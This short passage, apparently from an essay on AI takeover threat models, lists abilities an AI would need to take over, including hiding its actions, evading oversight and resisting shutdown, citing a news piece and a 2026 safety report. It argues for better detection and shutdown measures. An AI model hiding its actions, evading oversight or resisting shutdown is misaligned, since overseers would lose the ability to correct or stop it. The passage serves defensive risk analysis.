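Some obstacles are the same on every route. For example, an AI that people can easily notice and switch off would struggle to take over by any of them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The hacking results since then suggest progress on gaining access, but much less is known about the other abilities.

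If the last ability to arrive is one that several takeover routes need, those routes could open at almost the same time. A government that had guarded only against the route it expected first would then have little time to prepare for the others. Better detection and more reliable ways to shut down an AI would help against all of them.
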